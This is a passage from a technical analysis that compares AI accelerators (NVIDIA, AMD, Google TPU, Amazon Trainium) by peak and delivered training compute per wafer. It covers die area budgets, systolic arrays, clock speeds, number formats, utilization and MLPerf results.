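The ratios so far compare single products, but a cap on 5 nm and newer wafers would apply to everything a designer makes on those nodes. Epoch AI's sales table, published in January 2026, lists how many of each chip were sold each quarter. Dividing those numbers by the working packages per wafer, again calculated at 70% die yield, gives the number of wafers each quarter's chips required.

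The next table shows the average H100-equivalents per wafer at FP8 speeds, where one H100-equivalent is 1.98 PFLOP/s. The calculation counts only compute dies and assumes NVIDIA's Blackwell dies are at the reticle limit. It leaves out AMD's older MI250X, which TSMC makes on a 6 nm process. AMD shipped about 30,000 of them in the first quarter of 2024, and including them at their INT8 speed would lower AMD's average for that quarter from 62 to about 26. By the fourth quarter, the difference would be about 3.

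| Quarter of shipment | NVIDIA | AMD | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 34 | 62 | not known |
| Q2 2024 | 32 | 62 | not known |
| Q3 2024 | 32 | 62 | not known |
| Q4 2024 | 35 | 62 | not known |
| Q1 2025 | 38 | 62 | not known |
| Q2 2025 | 44 | 65 | at least 17 |
| Q3 2025 | 47 | 83 | at least 21 |

Google's figures begin in mid-2025 because before then it sold many units of the TPU v5e, a small chip whose die area is unpublished. Amazon's average is at least 12 in every quarter, assuming it shipped only Trainium2 chips, each with two dies of the maximum size.

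In early 2024, NVIDIA averaged well below the 41 H100-equivalents per wafer that H100s alone would provide, because a fifth to a quarter of its units were H20s. The H20 is a version of the H100 for China, which NVIDIA slowed to 0.15 H100-equivalents to comply with export rules. A wafer of H20s provides only about 6 H100-equivalents. The H20s lowered NVIDIA's compute per wafer by about a fifth in the first three quarters of 2024. The average then rose as H20 sales ended and Blackwell replaced the H100.

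### Checking against Epoch AI's wafer estimates

Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA used 5.4% of the world's 3 nm and 5 nm logic wafers in 2024 and 7.4% in 2025. NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon together used 7.1% in 2024 and about 10% in 2025. Epoch AI's quarterly supply figures add up to 2.5 million of these wafers in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, so NVIDIA used about 135,000 in 2024 and 283,000 in 2025.

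Epoch AI assumes that chips are sold ten weeks after their wafers are finished, so it assigns 77% of each quarter's sales to wafers from the previous quarter. On that basis, NVIDIA's 2024 wafers became chips totaling 4.2 million H100-equivalents, including some H20s that NVIDIA later wrote off. That is 31 H100-equivalents per wafer. The bottom-up method gives 33 for the same chips, about 6% more.

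This agreement shows only that the assumptions here are close to Epoch AI's. Epoch AI derives its wafer counts from the same chip counts, so the chip counts cancel out in the compute per wafer and leave only its own estimates of dies per wafer and yield. A regulator with TSMC's records of wafers shipped to each customer could check the figures independently.

The shares for the four designers imply that AMD, Google and Amazon used about 42,000 wafers in 2024. Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by their fastest 8-bit format, which for the TPUs of that period is INT8. On that basis, the chips made from these wafers add up to about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, or 45 per wafer. This appears to put the three designers ahead of NVIDIA, but counting the TPUs in FP8 halves Google's total and lowers the average to 33.

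AMD also raises that average. Its chips probably needed only about 10,000 of the wafers to provide some 630,000 H100-equivalents. That leaves Google and Amazon with 32,000 wafers and about 780,000 H100-equivalents in FP8, or 24 per wafer, which is about 60% of the H100's 41. Rounding in the published shares alone could put the 24 anywhere from 22 to 26. In INT8, Google and Amazon would reach about 40 per wafer, roughly matching the H100.

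The custom chips' average of 24 converts to about 48 PFLOP/s per wafer, which is above the minimums of 35 for Trillium and 25 for Trainium2. Epoch AI therefore probably assumes dies somewhat smaller than the reticle limit for at least some of these chips, and the lowest ratios in the first table may be too low.

The calculation for 2025 is much rougher because Epoch AI's sales table covers NVIDIA only until late October, and many of the year's wafers became chips in early 2026. Extending October's sales rate to March 2026 and adding the 700,000 H200s in stock gives about 35 H100-equivalents per wafer. This figure is probably too low because NVIDIA's shipments were still growing and it was building up inventory.

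Epoch AI's publications also differ on how many wafers AI chips use. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives the four designers about 11% of leading-edge logic capacity in both 2024 and 2025, while another Epoch AI analysis gives 12% for 2025. The 7.1% figure for 2024 fits Epoch AI's other numbers better. It corresponds to 177,000 wafers, which at $17,500 each would cost about $3.1 billion, Epoch AI's estimate of what the designers spent on logic that year. If the true share were higher, every designer's compute per wafer would be lower, but the ratios between designers would change only if the undercount were proportionally larger for some than for others.

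### A forecast that counts packaging wafers

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* (2025) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that NVIDIA would use 535,000 wafers that year. This count cannot serve as a second check, because dividing NVIDIA's output by it would make the company's chips look about half as efficient as they are.

The forecast almost certainly counts CoWoS packaging wafers. If 535,000 wafers are 77% of the total, the total is about 695,000. That is close to the roughly 640,000 CoWoS wafers implied by Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 and far above Epoch AI's figure of 380,000 logic wafers for the four designers. Morgan Stanley's figure of 85,000 wafers for Google's TPU v6 is also close to Epoch AI's 81,000 CoWoS wafers for TPUs. Epoch AI also says that Morgan Stanley's chip forecasts from the same month are based on packaging allocations.

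The forecast of 1.1 million Trainium2 chips from 30,000 wafers works out to 37 per wafer, which would make each package about 1,200 mm². If Trainium2 has four memory stacks, as Trainium3 does, they take up 484 mm² and leave about 700 mm² for logic. A logic wafer would then yield 63–70 PFLOP/s, or 0.8 to 0.9 times as much as a wafer of H100s.

This is weak evidence. The same forecast put Trainium3 output at 180,000 chips from 16,000 wafers, or 11 per wafer, when a wafer would allow about 17 even with dies at the reticle limit. Some of those wafers may have been meant for chips finished after the end of the year, and a similar mismatch could distort the figure for Trainium2. Epoch AI is also least confident in its Amazon estimates. It cut its total for Trainium2 from 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed the number.

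### Rankings that survive the uncertainty in yield

The ratios so far assume equal yields. Epoch AI's range for die yield is 50–85%, so a ratio would change by a factor of 1.7 if one chip's yield were at the bottom of that range and the other's at the top. The next table applies that factor in both directions, on top of the uncertainty in area.

| Comparison | Ratio at equal yields | Ratio at any yields from 50% to 85% |
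|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 to A100, BF16 | over 1.3 | over 0.76 |
| TPU v5p to H100, FP8 | 0.22–0.46 | 0.13–0.79 |
| Trillium to H100, FP8 | 0.43–0.82 | 0.25–1.4 |
| Maia 100 to H100, BF16 | 0.80 | 0.47–1.35 |
| Ironwood to Rubin, FP8 | 0.31–0.56 | 0.18–0.96 |
| Ironwood to MI355X, FP8 | 0.48–0.79 | 0.28–1.35 |

The H100's lead over the TPU v5p and Rubin's lead over Ironwood survive every combination, though both are results for FP8 only.

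Extreme differences in yield are unlikely in most of the other cases. The Maia 100 and H100 dies are almost the same size, so Microsoft's chip would need a yield about a quarter higher to catch up, perhaps through much better salvage. The MI355X's compute dies are at most a quarter the size of Ironwood's, so AMD's yield should be higher, which would widen its lead. The TPU v4 probably also keeps its lead over the A100, whose die is at least 38% larger and would need a yield about 1.3 times as high to catch up. Trillium trails the H100 in FP8 at any yield if its die is near the reticle limit, but not if its die is 500 mm².

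The TPU 8t and Rubin can't be ranked yet because the 8t's die area is unpublished, and it affects the comparison more than any plausible difference in yield. Trainium2 and Trainium3 probably provide less compute per wafer than the GPUs on their nodes, but only Amazon can confirm this. For all three custom chips, a published die area would improve the comparison more than better yield estimates would.

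## What on the die decides compute per area

Custom AI chips leave out everything that AI does not use, but on the 5 nm and 3 nm nodes, most of those with reasonably well-known die areas do not provide more compute per area than GPUs. The main reason is that arithmetic circuits fill only a small part of any accelerator. Much of the rest supplies those circuits with data, which a custom chip needs as much as a GPU does.

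### The area budget

Because a multiplier and its adder together do two operations per clock cycle, compute density is:

compute density = 2 × multipliers per mm² × clock speed

The table splits several chips' BF16 density into these two factors. The TPU v4 and v5p counts come from Google. The GPU and Cerebras counts follow from published core counts and speeds, and the Trillium count is inferred, as explained below.

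| Chip | Node | 16-bit multipliers | Clock, GHz | Multipliers per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 7 nm | 131,072 | 1.05 | over 218 |
| A100 | 7 nm | 110,592 | 1.41 | 134 |
| TPU v5p | 5 nm | 131,072 | 1.75 | at least 153 |
| Trillium | 5 nm | 262,144 | 1.75 | at least 306 |
| H100 | 5 nm | 270,336 | 1.83 | 332 |
| MI300X (compute dies) | 5 nm | 311,296 | 2.1 | 354 |
| WSE-3 | 5 nm | 7.2 million | 1.1 | 156 |

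Multipliers take up a small part of an AI chip. Etched, a US start-up that designs a rival chip, estimated in 2024 that a 16-bit multiplier and its adder take about 10,000 transistors. At that size, the H100's 270,336 multiplier-adder pairs use 2.7 billion of its 80 billion transistors, or about 3%. Etched stood to benefit from a low figure, but even if the true share were three times as high, about 90% of the transistors would still do something else. The matrix unit was not the largest part of Google's TPU v2 either, according to AnandTech's *Hot Chips 2020 Live Blog* (2020). When Google doubled the number of multipliers in the TPU v3 on the same 16 nm process, the die grew by only 6%.

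On-chip memory, or SRAM, takes much more space. One bit takes about 0.021 square micrometres on TSMC's 5 nm process and on most versions of its 3 nm process. The 384 MB on Google's TPU 8i would cover about 65 mm² if made on 3 nm, not counting the circuits that read and write it. Because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking, a new node mainly makes room for more logic.

Control and vector circuits take another share of the die. A GPU switches between thousands of threads to stay busy while some of them wait for data, and each thread needs its own registers. NVIDIA's V100 has about 20 MB of registers. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM* on how far chip design can substitute for newer manufacturing processes, counts the large register file among the overheads that more specialized designs avoid. A TPU's compiler schedules data movement in advance, so the chip needs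 neither these threads nor hardware-managed caches. It still has vector units, and SparseCores took up about 5% of the TPU v4's die.

The same article also lists 64-bit arithmetic (FP64) as an overhead. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of significant bits, which is 53 in FP64 and 8 in BF16, so one FP64 multiplier is about as large as 44 BF16 multipliers. The H100 has 8,448 FP64 units, whose multipliers would take up the space of about 370,000 BF16 multipliers, more than the tensor cores contain. Dropping FP64 would free only around 5% of the die. By this crude comparison, that could fit enough extra multipliers to double the H100's peak speed on paper, but not the memory and wiring they would need. Graphics functions take up even less area, because NVIDIA kept them in only a few of the H100's processor blocks.

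The last large item is communication. Links to other chips took 13% of the TPU v2's die. Links and HBM interfaces have to drive signals off the die, so they shrink much less than logic does, and they compete for space along the die's edge. Putting these circuits on separate dies, as Ironwood and the MI300X do, frees area on the compute dies.

### How a systolic array works

In an ordinary processor, a multiplication needs an instruction, two reads from registers and a write. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, explains that in matrix multiplication on a CPU these steps use far more energy than the arithmetic. Google's solution was the systolic array, a grid of multipliers and adders in which each cell connects only to its neighbours. One common version multiplies data by a 256 × 256 block of weights as follows:

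1. The chip loads one weight into each cell.
2. A row of 256 data values enters from the left, one value for each row of the grid. Each value enters one cycle after the value above it.
3. In every cycle, each cell multiplies the value from its left by its weight and adds the product to the partial sum from above. It then passes the value to the right and the new sum downwards.
4. Finished sums leave at the bottom, while the next rows of data follow directly behind.

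A value read once from memory is used in 256 multiplications as it crosses the grid, and no cell needs its own instructions. Jouppi estimates that the design reuses fetched data more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead per operation more than tenfold.

Larger arrays share the circuits around them among more multipliers. An array of n × n cells has n² multipliers but only about 2n connections along the edges where data enters and results leave. A 16 × 16 array therefore has one edge connection for every 8 multipliers, and a 256 × 256 array has one for every 128. Small arrays also need more copies of the control logic for the same number of multipliers.

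The disadvantage of a large array is that a matrix rarely fills it exactly. If a layer has 300 × 300 weights, a 256 × 256 array has to process them in four blocks, and on average only 34% of its cells hold a weight. The figure is 61% with 128 × 128 arrays and 97% with 16 × 16 arrays. Developers can avoid most of this loss by making layer widths multiples of 256, which is easy in large language models.

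Google faced this trade-off when designing the TPU v2 and chose 128 × 128 arrays. Its simulations of image-recognition models compared three ways to arrange 65,536 multipliers. One 256 × 256 array was 22–30% busy, four 128 × 128 arrays were 37–48% busy, and sixteen 64 × 64 arrays were 38–52% busy. The first two options needed about the same area. The third needed more because the wires around each 64 × 64 array, rather than its multipliers, determined its area.

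GPUs use much smaller units. The H100 divides its multipliers among 528 tensor cores with 512 each, so fewer sit idle when a matrix doesn't fit the units evenly. But it has to supply data and instructions to hundreds of separate places on the die.

### Trillium and the TPU v5p

Google returned to 256 × 256 arrays with Trillium. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, report that Trillium has twice the v5p's peak speed on the same N5 node, with similar silicon area and much lower power. They attribute the increase to the larger arrays.

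Each Trillium array has four times as many multipliers as a v5p array, yet the chip is only twice as fast. Google would explain this if it had also halved the number of arrays from eight to four. Four 256 × 256 arrays at the v5p's 1.75 GHz would reach 0.918 PFLOP/s, Trillium's published speed, but so would eight arrays at half that clock speed.

If Trillium does have four arrays, Google doubled the multipliers without adding any rows. Eight arrays of 128 rows and four arrays of 256 rows both have 1,024 rows in total. Adding eight more of the old arrays would have doubled both the rows and the on-chip bandwidth needed to supply them with data.

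Array size may not explain the whole gain, though. Google found no area difference between one large array and four smaller ones at 16 nm, although wires have improved less than multipliers since then. Trillium has only two HBM stacks, while the v5p's 95 GB implies six stacks of 16 GB. Removing four memory interfaces would have freed area and power for arithmetic.

The area comparison is an outside estimate. Trillium's die is probably near the reticle limit, but production costs are consistent with a v5p die as small as 450 mm². At that size, the v5p would have about 290 multipliers per square millimetre, against Trillium's 306, and most of the speedup would come from using more silicon. Trillium is good evidence that larger arrays help, but it doesn't establish that they doubled compute per area.

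### Clock speed, voltage and heat

A faster clock gives more compute from the same silicon, but it uses more energy. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to voltage squared times clock speed, and a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. If voltage rises in step with the clock, a chip that runs 20% faster uses 73% more power and 44% more energy per operation. Running it 20% slower cuts power by almost half.

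The TPU v4's slow clock lowers its compute per wafer. The chip has more multipliers than the A100 on a smaller die, but they run at 1.05 GHz instead of 1.41 GHz. At the A100's clock speed, the v4 would reach 0.37 PFLOP/s instead of 0.275, and its compute per wafer would be a third higher. In return, the v4 uses less power than the A100, which Google found used 1.3 to 1.9 times as much in systems of similar size.

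Patel and colleagues give three reasons for Google's caution. Google values uptime, and chips that run close to their limits fail more often. Until 2023, its main AI work was recommending content and ads, which needs less arithmetic per byte of data than language models do. Google also had little reason to advertise a high peak speed while it used most TPUs itself, whereas NVIDIA and AMD calculate theirs from the highest clock speed a chip can reach, even briefly. The first reason has a physical basis, since chemical wear roughly doubles with each 10–15 °C rise in temperature, according to ServeTheHome's report on Google's Hot Chips 2026 presentation.

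Patel and colleagues say that power is the main constraint on how fast Google can deploy TPUs. A company short of power should choose a lower clock and buy more silicon, while one short of silicon should choose a higher clock and use more power. Ironwood can adjust its voltage and clock as it runs. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy describe a target of 30% more throughput per data centre from the same power budget.

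Heat limits every large chip, custom or not. Until about 2004, smaller transistors ran at lower voltages, so power per square millimetre stayed constant. Since then, engineers have been able to put more transistors on a die than they can run at full speed at once. Fuchs and Wentzlaff estimated in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019) that an 800 W limit would cut the throughput of an 800 mm² chip on a 5 nm process by about 70%. Their model used data sheets from more than 2,600 CPUs and GPUs and describes general transistor activity, not systolic arrays. Large memories partly avoid the problem because most of their cells are idle at any moment.

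### Lower precision

Number formats with fewer bits save more area than any other design choice. As a rule, multiplier area scales with the square of the number of significant bits. BF16 has eight significant bits and FP16, the older 16-bit format, has 11, so a BF16 multiplier is about half the size of an FP16 one. A common FP8 format has four, so its multiplier needs about a quarter of the area of a BF16 multiplier.

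Google adopted BF16 because its software already stored 32-bit numbers by keeping only their first 16 bits. Jouppi explains that the TPU v2 multiplied numbers in that format and added the products in 32 bits, so models gave the same results while the chip needed smaller multipliers. The 32-bit adders do not shrink with the input format, which limits the area saved.

Data movement limits the saving too. Halving the number of bits lets the same wires deliver only twice as many numbers, so peak speed usually doubles when the format halves, even though multiplier area would allow more. Rubin's FP8 speed is 4.4 times its BF16 speed, so NVIDIA must have added 8-bit multipliers beyond those it gets by splitting the 16-bit ones, along with ways to supply them with data.

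This gain is available to GPUs as well as custom chips. *Defying Moore* attributes the H100's lead on one language-model training test mainly to automatic conversion to FP8, and notes that the technique would also work on a more specialized chip. NVIDIA added FP8 to its GPUs three years before Google added it to TPUs.

### Separate chips for training and inference

Every function on a die takes up area, even when a workload does not use it. According to ServeTheHome, Google gave this as the reason for splitting its eighth TPU generation into separate training and inference chips. Training needs a lot of arithmetic and fast links between chips. Inference needs more memory per unit of compute, because the chip produces text one token at a time and rereads the model's weights and stored context for each one.

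| For each PFLOP/s in FP4 | TPU 8t (training) | TPU 8i (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip SRAM, MB | 10 | 38 |
| HBM, GB | 17 | 29 |
| HBM bandwidth, GB/s | 518 | 852 |

These ratios follow from the specifications Gupta and Mugazambi list. The 8i has almost four times as much SRAM per unit of compute, so more of the stored context can stay on the chip. It also replaces Ironwood's four SparseCores with one engine on the I/O die, which combines results from different cores and chips. The 8t keeps its SparseCores.

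The 8t is smaller than the 8i but has 25% more peak compute. A single chip for both training and inference would either carry the 8i's extra memory, which would add little in training, or often wait for data during inference. Designing two chips avoids this, but only a company with enough of both kinds of work can justify it.

### How much specialization can still gain

Specialization brings the largest gains when a field is new. Fuchs and Wentzlaff measured its contribution by dividing each chip's improvement by the improvement its transistors alone should have given. They called this ratio the chip specialization return. A value of 1 means all the progress came from better transistors.

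Fuchs and Wentzlaff's clearest case is Bitcoin mining, which repeats one fixed calculation. Moving from CPUs to custom chips brought a very large one-time gain. Throughput per square millimetre among the custom chips then rose about 510-fold in under four years, but transistors accounted for a factor of 307 and design for only 1.7. Similarly, GPU graphics frame rates rose 13- to 16-fold between the 65 nm and 16 nm generations, with design contributing a factor of 1.0 to 1.6. For neural networks on reprogrammable chips, design still contributed a factor of up to 6, but Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected this to level off as the field matured. Their "accelerator wall" is the point where transistors stop improving and designers have no large inefficiencies left to remove.

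The same method applies roughly to NVIDIA's later chips. *Defying Moore* estimates how much a circuit's area shrinks from one node to the next. Multiplying the resulting gain in density by the increase in clock speed shows how much peak speed per square millimetre should have risen without any change in design.

| Step | Format | Actual gain in density | Expected from node and clock | Left for design |
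|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | BF16 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| H100 to Rubin | BF16 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| H100 to Rubin | FP8 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

The Rubin rows assume dies at the reticle limit, and smaller dies would raise the results slightly. The node estimates are for logic and overstate how much memory and links shrink, so design contributed somewhat more than the last column shows. Still, the table suggests that NVIDIA's design gains since the H100 have come mostly from 8-bit arithmetic. Further gains of that kind depend on whether developers can train with even fewer bits.

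*Defying Moore* is more optimistic about specialization. It models a simplified AI chip called Galileo, which no one has built, on an old 12 nm process. One version matches the A100's peak 16-bit speed with a 498 mm² die, which the article presents as a 1.7-fold saving in area. But Galileo's assumed clock of 2.4 GHz is also 1.7 times the A100's 1.4 GHz, so at equal clocks the two would have the same compute density. That would still be impressive for a process that fits far less logic into the same area, but it comes from a simulation of a design with two HBM stacks instead of the A100's five. A larger version of Galileo, at the reticle limit, fell 22% short of the peak speed of a slower version of the H100.

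### Chips for one architecture or one model

Some start-ups argue that designers should make chips far more specialized. In June 2024, Etched announced Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Etched claimed that a server with eight Sohu chips would process more than 500,000 tokens per second with Llama 70B, a model with 70 billion weights.

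Each token takes about 140 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight, so Etched's claim implies 70 PFLOP/s for the server, or 8.8 PFLOP/s per chip. That is 4.4 times the peak FP8 speed of the H100, which is made on a process of the same family. If Sohu has one die at the reticle limit, its density would be at least 10.2 TFLOP/s per square millimetre. NVIDIA's Rubin, a programmable chip made on a newer process, has the same minimum density on paper, whereas Etched claimed to deliver it in practice. This comparison doesn't show whether Sohu performs as claimed.

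Taalas, a Canadian start-up, goes further and builds the weights of a single model into the chip's wiring. Its first product, announced in February 2026, runs Llama 3.1 8B at about 17,000 tokens per second for one user. That is far faster than GPUs serve a single user, but it uses only about 0.27 PFLOP/s of arithmetic from a die of about 815 mm². The speed comes from not fetching weights from memory, and it depends on storing them in very few bits, which Taalas acknowledged reduces quality somewhat. A model with DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights would need more than 80 such dies at the same density. Because the weights are fixed, the chip cannot do ordinary training, which changes them at every step.

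Critics of such chips point out that AI methods change faster than hardware. *Defying Moore* says a new chip typically takes about 18 months to develop. Google nearly ran into this problem in 2015, when batch normalization, a technique that made training much faster, appeared while engineers were designing the TPU v2. They had to enlarge the vector unit to support it. The same flexibility let the chip run transformers, which were first published in 2017, the year Google deployed it. Taalas responds that it changes only two layers of the chip for each new model, which takes about two months. This shortens the delay for a new set of weights but doesn't help if the underlying calculation changes.

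Even if methods stay the same, a calculation with one simple, fixed form leaves few ways to improve a chip after the first good design, according to Computer Architecture Today, a blog for computer architects. Bitcoin mining chips reached that point quickly, and a chip that runs only one kind of neural network could too.

### Gains that GPUs can share

NVIDIA and AMD can copy most of the techniques that raise compute per area. They already use low-precision formats, fast clocks and separate dies for links, and Rubin's more powerful tensor cores are a step towards larger arrays. NVIDIA also announced an inference-only design, the Rubin CPX, in 2025. AMD has moved scientific work to a sister chip of the MI455X, its main AI chip, so the MI455X can devote less area to FP64.

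Two gains are harder for a GPU maker to achieve. Very large arrays suit a company that can match its models' matrix sizes to its chips, but NVIDIA's customers use matrices of many shapes. Removing the threads, registers and caches would break the programming model that those customers' software relies on. Google could avoid both problems because it wrote its own compiler and most of the models its chips ran, though selling TPUs to outside customers now exposes it to more varied workloads.

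## From peak compute to delivered training compute

No training run sustains the peak speeds behind the per-wafer figures. Chips slow down to stay within their power limits, wait for data from memory and for one another, and stop when something fails. Delivered training compute is what remains after these losses. If custom chips lose a smaller share of their peak speed than GPUs do, they could have less peak compute per wafer and still deliver more training compute per wafer.

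### Utilization

Utilization is the share of the peak that a run actually uses:

utilization = operations the training needs ÷ (chips × peak speed × time)

Delivered compute per wafer is peak compute per wafer multiplied by utilization. Developers usually calculate the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training text, and call the resulting utilization model FLOPs utilization, or MFU. MFU excludes calculations that a chip repeats to save memory.

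A utilization figure should state its number format, because a chip's peak speed depends on the format. For example, training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that NVIDIA made for China. At the H800's BF16 peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, those hours could have supplied about 10²⁵ FLOP, so utilization was about 30%. Measured against the FP8 peak, it was about 15%, and DeepSeek did most of its multiplications in FP8.

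Meta reported achieving 38–43% of peak BF16 compute when training its largest Llama 3 model on H100s, and Google reported 46% for PaLM on TPU v4s. These are the companies' own figures for different models from different years, so a gap of a few percentage points is weak evidence of a difference between the chips.

### Clocks and power

The quoted peak speeds of GPUs assume that the chips run at their highest clock speed, which they cannot sustain for long. Patel and colleagues report tests on matrix multiplications shaped to run as fast as possible, unlike those in real workloads. NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, reached about 80% of its peak, Blackwell reached 70–79%, and AMD's MI300 series reached 50–69%. They attribute the shortfall to power delivery. Some benchmarks hide it by multiplying matrices full of zeros, which makes the transistors switch less and draw less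 power.

Krai, a UK benchmarking company, found a similar effect in a real workload. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), it reports that fine-tuning a language model took 30–35% longer on GH200s than on the same number of H200s. Both use the Hopper GPU, but the GH200s drew about 510 watts and the H200s about 700. Krai concludes that power largely explains the gap. That may be too strong, because a 27% cut in power should reduce speed by only about 10% if voltage falls in step with the clock. Either the voltage could not fall that far or the systems differed in some other way.

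The comparison between AMD and NVIDIA on 5 nm depends on sustained speed. A wafer of MI300X compute dies has 1.5 to 1.85 times the peak FP8 compute of a wafer of H100s. If the MI300X sustains 50–69% of its peak and the H100 sustains 80%, the ratio falls to between 0.95 and 1.6. An MLPerf result suggests a ratio near the middle of that range. xpu.pub's *AMD Emerges to Challenge Nvidia on MLPerf Training* found the MI300X slightly slower than the H100 when eight of each fine-tuned a language model. Since a wafer yields 15–40% more working MI300Xs than H100s, AMD's lead per wafer on that task is at most 15–40%.

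### Memory and communication

A chip with peak speed P and memory bandwidth B stays busy only if it does at least P ÷ B operations for each byte it fetches. The TPU 8t, with about 6.3 PFLOP/s in FP8 and 6.5 TB/s, needs about 965 operations per byte. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations and moves 3n² numbers, which is 2n ÷ 3 operations per byte in an 8-bit format. The matrices would have to be about 1,450 numbers wide to keep the chip busy with data from HBM. Smaller matrices and table lookups leave multipliers idle unless the data is already in on-chip memory.

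Trillium has twice the peak speed of the TPU v5p, but xpu.pub's *Nvidia and Google Train to Win* reports that 2,048 Trillium chips trained GPT-3 only 8% faster than 2,048 v5p chips in late 2024. This is probably because Trillium has fewer HBM stacks. Immature software may also have contributed, since this was Trillium's first appearance in the test. If both dies are near the reticle limit, a wafer of Trilliums has about twice the peak compute of a wafer of v5ps but delivered only about 8% more on this task.

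Communication slows training more as a cluster grows. A model too large for one chip has to run on many, which exchange intermediate results at every step. If the model stays the same and the number of chips doubles, each chip has half the arithmetic but usually more than half the communication. CoreWeave, a cloud company, trained DeepSeek-V3 to a benchmark's target in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 Blackwell GPUs and 2.02 minutes on 8,192, according to its statement to MLCommons. Four times as many GPUs were 2.7 times as fast, an efficiency of 69%, although CoreWeave called the scaling near-linear.

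Vendors can report much better figures by enlarging the model along with the cluster, so that each chip does enough arithmetic to hide the time spent on communication. Google's *tpu v4 benchmarking* measured utilization in this way. Jouppi claims 99% scaling efficiency on three quarters of Google's workloads with up to about 3,000 TPU v4s. That is a vendor's claim. Scaling efficiency also compares a large cluster with a smaller one, so a system can scale almost perfectly even if its utilization is low.

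### Failures

Large training runs stop often. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,000 H100s, about one every three hours. It still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so each interruption took up less than 19 minutes on average. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. If it still lost 19 minutes per stop, it would lose more than half its time.

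Goodput is the share of time spent on useful work. Google raises it by connecting racks of TPUs through optical circuit switches, which can redirect a link to different hardware. ServeTheHome reports that when a chip fails, the system replaces it with a spare and restarts from the last saved copy of the model. Patel and colleagues say that the benefit of adding chips to a job still shrinks as the job approaches 8,000 TPUs, because a larger group is more likely to include a faulty part.

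Some faults don't stop the run. Jouppi describes silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error, as worse than a failure, because operators have to detect the error before they can restart from a clean copy. Detection takes time, and operators may have to throw away the work done since the error.

### The 30% rule and the estimate for TPUs

Patel and colleagues give 30% of peak as a rule of thumb for NVIDIA GPUs in training, after these losses. They think a customer with strong engineers, such as Anthropic, could reach 40% on Ironwood, partly because Google states a more realistic peak. The 40% is an estimate of what is possible, not a measurement.

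Their case for TPUs also rests mostly on cost. They calculate that because an Ironwood costs so much less to own, Google would break even at 15% utilization against NVIDIA's GB300 at 30%. Lower cost does not make up for low utilization when compute is measured per wafer, because halving utilization halves the compute each wafer delivers.

### Ironwood, Blackwell and Rubin in MLPerf

The best common test is MLPerf Training, which the engineering consortium MLCommons runs twice a year. It measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality. Submitters choose which tests to enter and tune their own systems, so the results show what a vendor's engineers can achieve on a known task.

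In June 2026 MLCommons added a test based on DeepSeek-V3. Google entered it that month with NVIDIA GPUs, and in November with Ironwood. The next table shows each November time multiplied by the number of chips. The Ironwood times come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*. The other times come from that report and Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. The GB300 is the rack version of the Blackwell B300.

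| Accelerator | Chips | Minutes | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 256 | 31.96 | 8,182 |
| GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 8,223 |
| GB300 | 8,192 | 1.53 | 12,534 |
| GB300 | 10,240 | 1.38 | 14,131 |
| Ironwood | 2,048 | 5.03 | 10,301 |
| Ironwood | 4,096 | 2.62 | 10,732 |
| Ironwood | 8,192 | 1.70 | 13,926 |
| Rubin | 256 | 16.12 | 4,127 |
| Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 4,239 |

In clusters of 8,192 chips, Ironwood did 90% as much work per chip per minute as the GB300. The figure was 80% when 2,048 Ironwoods were compared with 1,024 GB300s, though Ironwood's larger cluster put it at a disadvantage. Ironwood's peak FP8 speed is 92% of the GB300's, so the two chips used similar shares of their FP8 peaks, with Ironwood slightly behind. These results do not support a 40-to-30 advantage for TPUs.

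The comparison changes if the GB300s trained partly in FP4, which Ironwood lacks. MLCommons (2026) noted that submitters in the June round used several FP4 methods, and the training times are a further hint that the GB300s used FP4. CoreWeave says that its 256 Rubins took 17.65 minutes and were 2.7 times as fast as its GB200s, which implies about 48 minutes for the GB200s. Google's 256 GB300s took 32 minutes, making them 1.5 times as fast as the GB200s. The GB300 has the same FP8 peak as the GB200 but 1.5 times the FP4 peak. Software could also explain the difference, since different operators ran the two systems. If FP4 is the reason, Ironwood delivered a far larger share of the peak in its fastest native format than the GB300 did, which is roughly what Patel and colleagues predicted.

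On one test, Rubin was 1.94 times as fast as the GB300 at 1,024 chips. NVIDIA (2026) rounds this to 2 and reports speedups of only 1.4 to 1.6 times on the other six tests. Rubin's peak compute is 3.5 times the GB300's in FP8, 2.3 times in FP4 and 1.6 times in BF16, so much of its FP8 advantage did not show up in the measured speedups.

But Rubin's software is new, and software can change these results quickly. The time on 8,192 GB300s fell from 2.02 to 1.53 minutes between June and November. That 32% speedup is larger than the gap between the GB300 and Ironwood. Across all tests, Hardwareluxx puts NVIDIA's gains on unchanged hardware at 20–85%.

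These runs are also too short to test goodput. At Meta's failure rate, 8,192 chips would run for about six hours between interruptions, but the longest run in the table lasted 32 minutes. Google claims that its training chips waited less than 3% of the time in a separate reinforcement-learning test. That figure measures how well the software coordinated two kinds of work, and the run took 18 minutes.

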